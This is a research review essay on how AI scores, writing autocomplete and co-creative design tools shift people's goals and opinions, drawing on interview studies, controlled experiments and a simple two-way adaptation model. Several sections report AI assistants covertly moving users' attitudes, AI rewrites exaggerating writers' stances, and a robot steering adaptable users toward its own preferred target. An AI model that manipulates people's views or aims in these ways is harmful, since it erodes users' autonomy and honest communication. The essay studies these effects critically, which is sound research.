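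P5, one of the most experienced of the 12, had worked there since before AdScoreAI was introduced and rejected the division. P5 believed that design means making visual adjustments so that an advert works, and that an advert that bores its maker won't interest anyone else. P5 lost all trust in the software when a picture of the Earth exploding scored highly in a project aimed at women. P5 also found it stressful that the software didn't explain low scores. P5 thought the system had slowed experienced people down but helped beginners, so it was good for the company overall. Yet P5 would still cite an image's winning score when asked to justify it.

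### The client always wanted clicks

One could object that none of this changes anybody's goal. Clients pay for adverts that sell, and designers in this industry tracked clicks long before AdScoreAI. On this view the score just makes the employer's goal harder to ignore, and a designer who would rather make something handsome still has that private goal when she goes home. (Whether the client's goal ought to prevail is a separate question.)

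The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) distinguishes perverse incentives from value capture, in which a person adopts a value from outside without adapting it to her own circumstances. *Value Capture* illustrates the difference with a magazine's rankings of American law schools. Administrators faced perverse incentives, because they had to chase a higher rank to keep donations and applicants even if they cared about other things. Many prospective students experienced value capture, because they came to care about the rank itself instead of working out what they wanted from a legal education.

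The objection is effectively that the advertising designers resemble the administrators. P5 certainly does, and P7 seems to. Both would presumably choose the better-looking advert if it scored as well, so their goals are unmet rather than changed.

Other cases are harder to classify. Nguyen also describes "application capture", in which a person still describes her values in the same words but uses a metric to decide whether she has lived up to them. His example is an academic who says he cares about truth but judges his articles by their citations. A designer who says she wants to make good adverts, but thinks a draft has improved only because its score went up, would also fit. Designers at the company compared drafts by score throughout, but they were following the company's rules, so their behaviour alone can't show that they had adopted the standard.

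One designer, by contrast, became less attached to the score after long use. The designer first tried to beat the benchmark by as much as possible, but after seeing how the adverts performed, concluded that a high score might not matter much and now stops once an advert beats the benchmark. Nguyen would probably call this the controlled use of a proxy, because the designer checked the score against what it was meant to predict and then gave it less weight.

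The objection also holds only if a higher score brings more clicks. P12 pointed out that nearly every advert the team delivers beats the benchmark's score, but not all of them go on to outperform it. If a designer spends time on adjustments that raise the score but not the clicks, the client gains nothing either.

The interviews can't show how many of the designers had changed their goals, because nobody recorded what they wanted before they started using AdScoreAI. One had worried about no longer being able to make the designs they wanted, and now reported being able to create "my desired designs with AI". Either this person has learned to express their own ideas in adverts that pass the model, or they have come to want the kind of advert that passes. The average length of service was 2.75 years, so most of the 12 must never have worked at the company without AdScoreAI.

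The sample also leans towards designers who like the software because, as Ogawa and colleagues acknowledge, those who disliked it most may have left or never joined. A manager picked the interviewees, and the interviewers worked for the parent company, which had developed AdScoreAI. These conditions make the designers' complaints more believable than their reports of contentment. A stronger study would run the before-and-after test from the bracket example on new recruits, using adverts instead of brackets and hiding the scores, and would follow up anyone who left.

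### Scores in controlled experiments

*Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* (Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people will follow a score that has nothing to do with their goal. Its 353 participants, recruited online from the general population, designed chairs by adjusting sliders and menus for features such as legs, colour and material. In a five-minute practice round, they made chairs they liked. In the next round, each person had to make chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique. The last round kept the same goal but added a score from 0 to 100 after every change.

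For about half the participants, the score measured how closely a chair resembled chairs that an earlier group had made for the same goal. The other participants received a score based on a random pattern, which differed for each person and was unrelated to the goal. The researchers told everyone they could decide how to use the score.

In the scored round, people made more changes, made them faster, and kept adjusting the same feature for longer. Each person's chairs also became less varied, but with the relevant score the median drop in variety was 0.048, compared with about 0.22 for complete convergence on the top-scoring chair. The random score did not divert people from their goal. When the researchers rescored those participants' chairs with the relevant measure, they did better than chairs from the unscored round. Nath and colleagues conclude that the scores influenced people's behaviour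 but did not seem to change their intent.

This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that people will try to raise any score they are shown, but it has limits. Everyone did the scored round last, so practice alone could have improved the chairs. Nobody had to reach a threshold score, and a random score is fairly easy to recognize as meaningless.

A score that is roughly right may be harder to resist than a random one. The people asked to make "unique" chairs came closest to facing such a score. Their relevant score was higher for chairs that resembled other people's, which is a poor measure of uniqueness, and they rated it no more useful than the random one. Yet their final scores were not significantly different from those of people making cheerful or dependable chairs, so some of them may have followed a score they didn't believe in.

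People may also change their work without seeing any score, because they expect an AI to judge it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. Some workers learned that a graduate student would rank the captions, and others that ChatGPT would. For both groups, the criteria were how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were.

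Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones (251 characters on average, against 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds against 94). For a given length, their captions were worse, whether humans or an AI graded them. Job applicants seem to make similar adjustments. *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, from the University of St. Gallen, describes 12 studies with 13,342 participants, in which people presented themselves differently when they assumed an AI was evaluating them. One of the researchers, Emanuel de Bellis, describes the result as "analytical, rule-compliant, predictable". Neither project studied designers, and longer captions are better evidence that writers changed their tactics than that they changed what they value.

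### Numbers and pictures

A designer can usually see both the design and its numbers, and the two may lead her to different choices. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) tested this in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* with 156 students at an American university, 29 of them drone hobbyists and 127 on an engineering design course. The students read a brief, such as monitoring wildfires, and chose the best drone from 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated designs. They chose from the same designs under three conditions, with 3D pictures alone, with performance figures alone, and with both.

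The table gives the share of choices that went to the design the researchers classed as optimal.

| Designs to choose from | Pictures only | Numbers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 97% | 64% |
| 8 | 1% | 48% | 30% |
| 16 | 1% | 41% | 24% |

The difference in accuracy between numbers alone and pictures alone was large. Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Here d ranged from 0.71 to 1.92 among the hobbyists and from 0.83 to 2.31 among the engineering students. Adding pictures to the numbers made choices less accurate, with d between 0.37 and 0.71 for hobbyists and between 0.30 and 0.63 for engineering students. Only the hobbyists' result with 16 designs was not statistically significant.

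People chose between two drone designs. The optimal drone could hover for 429 seconds and lift 50 kilograms, compared with 212 seconds and 27 kilograms for the more conventional one, and it cost $657 rather than $845. It also looked odd because its propellers were not level with its body. When shown only the numbers, 155 people chose the optimal drone, but 55 of them switched to the conventional one once they could see both designs. One student reasoned that the odd-looking drone was better on every metric and that its shape might be an advantage. Another, choosing from a longer list, doubted that the design with the best statistics would work in real life.

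The finding that numbers alone led to the best selections depends on how the experiment defined "best". Xu and colleagues ranked the drones with a formula that gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, cost and effective lift, which is the maximum lift minus the drone's own weight. Students with the numbers could see or work out all four, while the pictures showed none of them directly. The wildfire brief also called for steady flight in a crosswind and instructed students to consider factors the simulation might have missed. A student who rejected a lopsided drone because it might be unstable was following those instructions, but the analysis counted the choice as a mistake.

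The pictures changed people's choices but may not have changed what they wanted from a drone. People may have given more weight to a conventional appearance or used appearance as a clue to reliability.

The equal weights also affect which design counts as best. Among the 16 designs, the optimal drone cost $1,584 and hovered for 238 seconds, while a popular conventional one cost $806 and hovered for 194 seconds. The optimal drone could also lift more, but a buyer who cared mostly about price could sensibly choose the conventional one.

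*DesignTaste* (2026) shows that such weights can change which visual designs score higher. Its overall score counts originality for 30%, and at that weight the AI system ArtArk scores higher on average than award-winning works in two collections. The award winners score higher when originality counts for more than about 43% in one collection or 36% in the other. A designer who sees only the overall score can't tell that her disagreement is with the weight given to originality.

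There is not always a correct weight, either. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), a collection of professionals' judgements of AI-generated images, argues that disagreement among professionals is not always noise. Their preferences varied by field and criterion, and in some cases by individual. Averaging their judgements into one score would hide those differences from a designer who has good reasons for holding a minority view.

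### Comments instead of a score

*FeedQUAC* gives designers comments without a score or a target to meet. In its trial, eight designers worked on their own projects, most for at least 25 minutes, while the software took screenshots and an AI voice read out short remarks. The designers could ask for a remark or let a timer trigger one. They could also choose a character to deliver it, from a cheerleader to a grumpy critic, and they used the critic most.

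All eight participants found the AI's feedback low-stakes, whereas only three felt that way about feedback from people. One explained that an angry AI "doesn't have any power over me", unlike a supervisor. AdScoreAI did have power over designers, because it could hold up their work.

The comments still led two of the eight designers to turn to a feature that the AI had recommended. One was designing a headphone rest when the AI suggested adding soft padding. The designer had never thought of this, but realised that a rough edge might tear the headband. The designer now had a new criterion and could see why it mattered. AdScoreAI might have given an unpadded rest a low score, but it would not have explained why. Comments may therefore be more likely than scores to change what a designer wants, even though they are easier to refuse.

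Designers ignored many of the remarks. All eight received at least one that didn't suit their stage of work, such as advice on manufacturing for an early prototype. Four felt they had no control over the feedback, as distinct from the design itself. There was no comparison group, so the designer of the headphone rest might have thought of padding without the feedback.

The comparison with AdScoreAI also involves two differences at once, because AdScoreAI gave compulsory scores and the other system gave optional comments. The relaxed mood may have come from the feedback being optional rather than from its being in words. An experiment could separate the two effects by making comments compulsory for some designers and scores optional for others.

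*VizCrit* (2026) compared three kinds of automated feedback with 36 novice designers: textbook principles, remarks that drew attention to a problem, and remarks that gave a solution. Solutions supported design quality without hindering learning. They also made the novices feel more creative, though the researchers suspect that the sense of progress from making one suggested change after another inflated this feeling. Drawing attention to a problem did more to encourage reflection. It also leaves the designer to decide, by her own criteria, whether the problem is worth fixing.

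## How early suggestions set the direction of the work

An AI design partner can make suggestions while the designer is still working out what to make, before there is a draft to score or comment on. If she takes up the first suggestion, she may spend her later effort developing it, and she may never find out what she would have done without it.

Researchers have followed this process most closely in people writing short opinion pieces. Writing software can log every keystroke and suggestion, so researchers can see which ideas were on the screen before the writer took them up. A writer's opinion on a yes-or-no question is also easy to score, so researchers can give people an assistant that favours one side, chosen at random, and see whether their opinions move toward that side. Designers' aims are harder to score, and designers do much of their thinking in sketches that no program records.

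The findings apply to design only if designers use AI before they have settled on their goals, need less effort to judge a suggestion than to come up with an idea, and tend to accept a suggestion that seems good enough, even if it isn't what they had in mind.

Many designers meet the first condition, since about two-thirds of those in Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's survey had used AI while defining the problem. Participants in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026) preferred text prompts for early exploration and sketched later to refine a layout. The second condition probably holds more strongly in design than in writing, because an image generator can produce in seconds a picture that might take a designer an hour. The evidence for the third is only anecdotal. P14, a designer quoted in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), "grabbed the first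 coherent response" from an AI, then stopped to question it and found problems. Participants who described pausing like this also marked more constraints and possible problems on their sketches, but careful designers may be more likely to do both.

Design work also differs from essay writing in ways that could weaken the effect. The assistants in most of these experiments suggested words at the cursor unasked, whereas a chatbot responds only when prompted. The essays expressed beliefs about social media, but a design goal is something a person wants, often on behalf of a client with a written brief. The essay writers had no brief to check suggestions against. AI suggestions would therefore probably have most influence on whatever the brief leaves open, such as the style of a design or the relative weight of its criteria.

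### Reactive writing

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an AI assistant offered a continuation at the cursor. Each writer was randomly assigned a version of the assistant that argued either for or against social media. Immediately afterwards, each writer watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who stopped it at points such as the arrival of a suggestion and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning to write.

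Older theories of writing assume that people first search their memories for something to say and then put it into words. Many of these writers started that way but soon switched to a three-step routine that Bhat and colleagues call reactive writing.

First, a suggestion that appears when a writer pauses to think takes her attention, and she reads it instead of thinking. P6 described this happening while composing a thought: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." P6 found this so disruptive that they tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. P4 pointed out that the AI took one second to do something that would have taken P4 some time.

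In the second step, agreement-governed inclusion, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, mostly based on whether she agrees with it. P15 had planned to write "more on the positives" of social media but was given the critical assistant, and accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which P15 had intended to cover. P15 explained that the suggestions, though negative, "weren't wrong".

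P15's test is easy to pass, because there are many true things to say about social media, both good and bad. Whoever chooses which of them to show a writer has a lot of influence over the essay, even if she rejects everything she thinks is false. The same would apply to a designer working on a chair, which could reasonably be light, stackable, repairable, cheap or easy to clean. She can't prioritize all of these at once. If she only asks whether each suggested criterion is reasonable, she will say yes to nearly all of them, and the chair will depend on which ones the software happened to offer first.

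Good prose also made suggestions easier to accept. P1 thought the sentences sounded as if someone who had researched the topic wrote them, and began accepting them without reading to the end. A polished AI image may persuade a designer in a similar way, separately from any fixation on its details.

The third step is post-hoc personalisation, in which the writer adapts the suggestion to her own voice and experience. P7 accepted a sentence beginning "overall, social media is good for society", took out "overall" because it overstated the claim, and then added personal experience to explain why the sentence was true. P15 described this kind of editing as "the same ideas, but just written differently". By the end, the writer has put work into the idea and supported it with her own memories, so it is hard to say whose idea it is.

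A suggestion could set the topic even when the writer rejected it. Two writers, P5 and P12, both disagreed with a suggestion and argued against it, so they still wrote about its topic. Most of the writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete or change the text.

The interviews don't establish that anybody's goal changed. P15 set out to write one essay and wrote another, but might still have preferred the original if offered it ready-made. P2, who drifted from a neutral position, was "fine with it", which could mean a change of mind or just a lack of interest in a paid task. Three of the 19 participants found the assistant mainly intrusive. One of them, P6, a trained writer, complained that it jumped to examples before the overview was finished. People who already have a plan may be harder to divert, which would make experienced designers less susceptible than novices,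 but three people are too few to establish this.

### What the logs of 1,291 sessions add

Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. In 462 of these sessions, people wrote without AI.

People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but they finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. They seem to have spent much of the time they saved on writing reading suggestions, which were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If the people without AI had received suggestions on the same schedule, they would have paused long enough to see them for only 72 seconds. Attention capture would lead to extra time like this, but the logs don't record what people were thinking when they paused.

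To trace ideas, the researchers used a language model to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction or keeping in touch with friends. When a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times higher. Some of this increase came from suggested text that writers accepted, but the odds were still 1.65 times higher when the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves.

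The figure 3.97 multiplies odds, not probabilities, so it can sound larger than it is. If 10% of people would write about addiction without a suggestion, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 raises the share to about 31%, and multiplying by 1.65 raises it to about 15%.

These ratios have a serious weakness, because the assistant's suggestions responded to what the writer had already typed. Somebody who begins a sentence about teenagers glued to their phones will probably get a suggestion about addiction, but would probably have written about addiction anyway. The suggestion would come first in the log even though it hadn't caused what the writer said next. Writers influenced the assistant at least some of the time. Human raters found that 86% of the assistant's full sentences supported the side it had been set up to favour, but only 62% of its continuations did so when the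 writer had begun the sentence. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal".

The random assignment of the assistant's stance provides stronger evidence. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays written with it, a larger share than in the essays written without AI. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. Because the assignment was random, people who already worried about addiction should have been spread fairly evenly across the groups, so the difference in topics must have come largely from the assistant. However, this comparison can't show how much a single suggestion contributed or which of the three steps had the largest effect.

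### Experiments with opinionated assistants

These logs come from an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). Its 1,506 American participants replied to a mock discussion post asking whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third had an assistant whose suggestions favored social media, and a third had one whose suggestions opposed it. The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, which is several generations older than the models designers use now. The interviews for *Reactive Writers* also involved a GPT-3-based model. Newer models write more fluently, which could make people quicker to agree with them, but people have also had several years to become wary of AI prose.

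The researchers made the assistant favor one side by inserting a hidden instruction before the participant's text. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions still shifted to the participant's view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such reinforcement, so its suggestions would presumably shift toward the view of a writer who has made her position clear. Its own leanings would then matter most near the beginning, when she has typed very little.

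Judges who rated the essays sentence by sentence found that each assistant had shifted them towards its assigned side, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.5. The gap between the groups was present from the first sentence and stayed about the same as people wrote. It should have widened if a series of arguments had gradually won people over.

Participants then answered a survey on their own attitudes. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the essays. The comparison is rough because the essays and the survey used different scales, but it suggests that people wrote some things they didn't go on to believe.

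Convenience explains part of the effect on the essays. Essays finished in under 160 seconds shifted the most, but those that took four to six minutes also shifted, with an effect size of 0.34.

The experiment's main gap is that it has no record of participants' attitudes before they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for them in advance, because stating a view might have made people stick to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed before writing, but the assistant had shifted those answers too.

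In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and colleagues including Jakesch and Bhat published a study of how AI writing suggestions affect people's attitudes. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some with an assistant, based on GPT-3.5, that favoured such tests. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing unaided, and the list had a weaker effect. Something about receiving the suggestions while writing must therefore have added to the effect of the information in them.

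About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too. This is stronger evidence of influence than it may seem, because this group probably includes many people who opposed the assistant's position. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. Without its influence, the attitudes of those who accepted nothing would likely be further from its position than those of the average person who wrote alone.

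In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, this time running on GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who used it moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Because their earlier opinions were recorded, initial differences between the groups are much less likely to explain the result.

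The researchers also warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, who worked on the study, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. One reason may be that a general warning doesn't identify which suggestion is slanted or what it leaves out. P15 would probably have accepted the same criticisms after a warning, because they were true. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared with the suggestions.

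The study measured attitudes soon after participants finished writing, so the shift may have faded within days. Its assistants were also deliberately one-sided. The owner of a design tool could bias its assistant in the same way, but an ordinary assistant probably has weaker and less consistent leanings, so its users might shift less, or in directions nobody has thought to measure.

### Thinking before asking the AI

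Naaman turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows "the seed" of the idea is his, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of as many arguments as they could for a health claim, such as that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own before they could use it.

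People who started with the AI produced ideas that shared more wording with its suggestions (a score of 0.899, against 0.648 for the others; d = 0.75). They also felt less autonomy and less ownership of the result. They submitted fewer ideas, an average of 3.9 against 5.6, but this difference could be due to chance because there were so few participants (p = 0.063). The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

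The result on overlap is less impressive than it seems, because the second group had to write three ideas before seeing any from the AI. This alone would have lowered their overlap even if they had copied freely afterward. A fairer comparison would include only the ideas people added after they had access to the AI. It would show whether thinking first changes how people respond to suggestions or only guarantees that some of the final list is their own.

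Even a guarantee like that could be useful in design. A designer who writes down three directions before opening a chatbot can compare its suggestions with them, unlike the advertising designers who began "without imagining the goal". But Qin and colleagues told participants which claim to support, so they could vary their arguments but not their aim. The experiment therefore can't show whether thinking first helps people keep their own goals.

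Outside writing, the order in which people see information seems to matter only a little. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues. An AI summary moved attitudes slightly more at the top of the page than in the middle, but its position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. These participants only read a page, whereas someone who builds on the first suggestion may be less willing to change direction later, because that would mean throwing work away.

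### Editing an AI draft until it seems right

People often defend AI drafts by saying that a person checks them and can edit them until they match what she means. A designer who generates a layout and then adjusts it can make the same defence.

Changes of meaning can be hard to spot. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The models significantly changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for such cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When correcting the grammar, one model wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the student's conclusion, producing a sentence that reads smoothly but makes no sense.

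In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy AI use was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The random assignment therefore can't show that heavy use caused the neutrality.

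Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested the defence more directly in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, first released in April 2026. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words on each proposition. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, in versions available in mid-2025, then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between the two versions.

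Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's merely to avoid effort.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The comparison included the writers' edits and excluded cases where writers had preferred their own version. Readers judged writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with AI, on 100-point scales. The average difference across 20 such scales was largest, at 10.5 points, when the AI had only the writer's rating. It was still about five or six points when the AI had the writer's whole paragraph.

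To test whether the AI had revealed the writers' real opinions better than their own clumsy paragraphs did, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves. The impressions were less accurate with AI. Most writers also disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. A writer's feeling that a draft is right is therefore weak evidence that readers will understand what she meant.

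Writers in the study were free to edit, but most made no edits, so the results don't show what careful editing could achieve. The writers had no stake in the result, and a person writing to her employer would presumably check the text more carefully. The researchers also didn't measure whether the writers' opinions changed. Someone who approved an overconfident paragraph may have become more confident, or may not have noticed the difference.

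In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw notices about the typical effects of AI, for example that it tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge the notice before editing and again before choosing. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. They were fairly close to the well-timed warning that Williams-Ceci proposed, but they described AI writing in general, not the paragraph on the screen. A warning that highlighted the sentence where the draft went further than the writer had would be a better test.

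The writers in these studies had done what Naaman recommends. They wrote down a rating, their reasons and a full paragraph before the AI wrote anything, yet they endorsed a version that gave readers a different impression. Thinking first may help people form their own views, but they still have to compare the AI's draft with those views.

Röttger and colleagues had more success changing the software. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Having it write several drafts, and using a trained model to pick the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own level of extremity, cut the exaggeration by more than half. But writers then preferred the AI's version only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without the change. The selected drafts also had less of the clarity and confidence that the writers had liked. A company that trains its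 assistant on users' preferences would therefore have little reason to make it more faithful to their views.

Designers may face a similar problem when they show AI-generated images to clients. A rough pencil sketch looks unfinished, so a client can see that the designer hasn't decided on the materials or the proportions. A polished rendering of the same idea makes those choices look settled, including details the software added to fill in the picture. If the client approves it, details the designer never chose could become requirements. This is a conjecture, which researchers could test by showing some clients a designer's sketch and others an AI rendering of it, then asking which features they think she has decided on.

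## How designer and AI adapt to each other over many turns

In the writing experiments, the assistant had a fixed leaning, and researchers measured how far it moved the writer. Many design tools, however, also learn from their users. When a designer and such a tool take turns on the same work, each responds to what the other has just done. The tool's suggestions may come to match the designer's preferences without anyone knowing which of the two changed.

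Few studies have looked at adaptation in both directions. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews 50 works on people and AI in several fields. In 23 of them, the person and the AI interacted only once, so neither adapted. The AI adapted to the person in 8, the person adapted to the AI in 12, and both adapted in 7.

### A game level editor that takes turns

*Friend, Collaborator, Student, Manager* (Guzdial, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes Morai Maker, an editor for Super Mario Bros.-style game levels. The designer starts with an empty level and places blocks, decorations and other pieces from a palette. When she presses "End Turn", the AI adds pieces one by one while the screen scrolls to show each one. On her next turn, she can keep the additions, delete them or build around them. The AI can only add pieces, partly because the researchers didn't want it to undo what the designer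 intended.

In the first study, 91 people, mostly students, each built two levels, with up to 15 minutes per level. Each person worked with two of three AI partners, which differed in how much of the level they took into account. One used only a two-by-two patch of squares, while another used almost the whole level. Seven people never used one or both of their partners, which left 84 to analyse. No partner was clearly the best. One participant thought the partner with the widest view "seemed more creative", while another was disappointed by the same partner's lack of creativity. On average, participants deleted 60% of what the AI added.

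Since no fixed partner suited everyone, the researchers built one that learned during the session. They first trained it on the sessions from the earlier study. It then received a reward of +0.1 for each addition the designer kept and −0.1 for each one she deleted. Each reward applied only to the location of that addition, so deleting a ground tile in one spot did not make ground tiles less likely elsewhere. It also kept a list of deleted additions and never repeated them in the same session.

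The AI kept filling the gaps in one designer's level with ground, and the designer, P11, exclaimed, "Quit filling in the gaps!" Each time he deleted a block, the AI learned to leave that spot alone but not that he liked gaps.

In the second study, 14 designers with published games built two levels each while thinking aloud. The AI kept what it had learned from the first level when they started the second. The designers deleted 45% of the AI's additions. Nine of the 14 said they preferred the tool with the AI, two preferred it without, and three had no preference. Seven felt that the AI was collaborating with them, and nine that it was adapting to them.

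Nine of the 14 designers also said the AI had helped more with the second level than with the first, as one would expect if it was learning. This is weak evidence, because if each designer had picked one of the two levels at random, nine or more would have picked the second about 21% of the time. The designers had also practised on the first level by then, which could explain the difference.

### Why fewer deletions don't show a better AI

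Guzdial and colleagues rightly caution against a strong interpretation of the fall in deletions from 60% to 45%. It may not mean that the AI had learned what designers wanted, because between the studies the researchers changed the AI, replaced students with published designers, let people work wherever they felt comfortable, and added a button that removed all of the AI's latest additions at once.

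The ban on repeats could also lower the deletion rate by itself, even if the AI's new ideas suit the designer no better than before. Suppose the AI makes ten additions and the designer deletes six, three of which are pieces that she had already deleted in an earlier turn. Without those three repeats, she would delete three out of seven, so the rate would fall from 60% to 43%.

The participants may also have become more accommodating. P8 planned to "just add some blocks to satisfy its needs" and changed his design to make the AI's odder additions fit. P2 said "I'll stick to its idea", though she would rather have used the tool without the AI. In the Fusion 360 study, the student who made the one successful bracket had complained of making similar accommodations.

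The learning rule rewards accommodation and approval equally. If P8 keeps a block he finds odd and rebuilds part of the level around it, the AI receives the same +0.1 as if he had loved it. The deletion rate is ambiguous too, since a designer may delete less because the AI has improved, because he has stopped objecting to its additions, or because he has come to like them. Researchers could separate the AI's adaptation from the designers' by switching off the AI's learning for half of the designers. If deletions still fell over the session in that group, the change would have to come from the designers.

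P10, who had worked in industry, independently and in universities, could imagine using the tool for inspiration, but said she "would have found it more inhibiting than useful" if she had had more specific goals. The designers only had to make a level above or below ground, so they had few fixed aims, which probably made it easier to accommodate the AI and enjoy working with it. Her prediction is plausible, and a study that gave designers a detailed brief could test it.

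### A model of two-way adaptation

Agreement between a designer and an AI is poor evidence of who has changed, as a simple model with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 describes how difficult a game level should be. The designer starts at 0 and the AI's additions start at 10. On each turn, the designer moves 20% of the gap towards the AI, and the AI moves 5% of the gap towards her. After one turn she is at 2 and the AI is at 9.5, so the gap has shrunk from 10 to 7.5. They eventually meet at 8, so she has moved 8 points and the AI has moved 2.

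To find the general result, let d be the designer's position and a the AI's. Let p be the share of the gap that she covers each turn, and q the share that the AI covers. Their positions after the next turn are:

d′ = d + p(a − d)

a′ = a − q(a − d)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the new gap:

a′ − d′ = (1 − p − q)(a − d)

The gap therefore shrinks by the same proportion every turn, which is 25% here. As long as p + q is more than 0 and no more than 1, it closes steadily without either side overshooting. On every turn the designer covers p units for every q that the AI covers. By the time they meet, she has covered p/(p + q) of the original gap. If they started at d₀ and a₀, they meet at:

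L = d₀ + (a₀ − d₀) × p/(p + q)

If the designer moves 20% and the AI 5% (p = 0.20, q = 0.05), this gives 10 × 0.20/0.25 = 8. If the rates are reversed, it gives 10 × 0.05/0.25 = 2.

| Turn | Designer and AI when she moves more | Designer and AI when the AI moves more | Gap in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 and 9.5 | 0.5 and 8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 and 9.1 | 0.9 and 6.5 | 5.6 |
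| 10 | 7.5 and 8.1 | 1.9 and 2.5 | 0.6 |
| In the end | 8 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

The gap is the same in both cases on every turn, because it depends only on the sum of p and q. A researcher who measured only agreement, for example by counting deletions, would get the same results whether the designer had moved four-fifths of the way or one-fifth. One AdScoreAI user told Ogawa and colleagues, "now I'm used to it", which would fit either case.

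Researchers could tell the cases apart by recording where the designer and the AI each start. Before the first turn, they could ask the designer to choose among sample levels, and they could log what the AI adds to a standard level.

In the model, both sides move at once, whereas in Morai Maker they take turns. This difference hardly matters, because if the designer moves first in each round and the AI then responds to her new position, they meet at 8.33 instead of 8. A more important limitation is that the designer's position in the model is what she works towards, which may differ from what she wants. P8, for example, adjusted his level to suit the AI, but might have taken his original version if someone had offered it ready-made. Knowing the starting positions would show who had moved, but not whether anyone's goal had shifted.

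If the AI never learns (q = 0), a designer in the model who gives way at all will eventually end up where the AI started. This can take a long time. At 1% per turn, she would have moved less than one point after ten turns, so in a short session the speed of adaptation matters more than where it ends.

### Models that hold one side still

Robotics researchers have built systems around a model in which the person's goal can change. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), people used a joystick to guide a robot arm clearing bottles from a table. The program made its own estimate of which bottle was best to pick up, and might favor one because the other was too heavy, for instance. The model assumes that when the robot heads for a different bottle from the one the person chose, she switches to the robot's bottle with probability α and otherwise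 keeps her own.

The robot estimates α during the task. It steers people who seem adaptable towards its preferred bottle and gives way to those who seem stubborn, to keep their trust. If α is 0.2 and the robot's intention is always clear, a person has a 20% chance of switching at each disagreement, so the chance that she still wants her own bottle after ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

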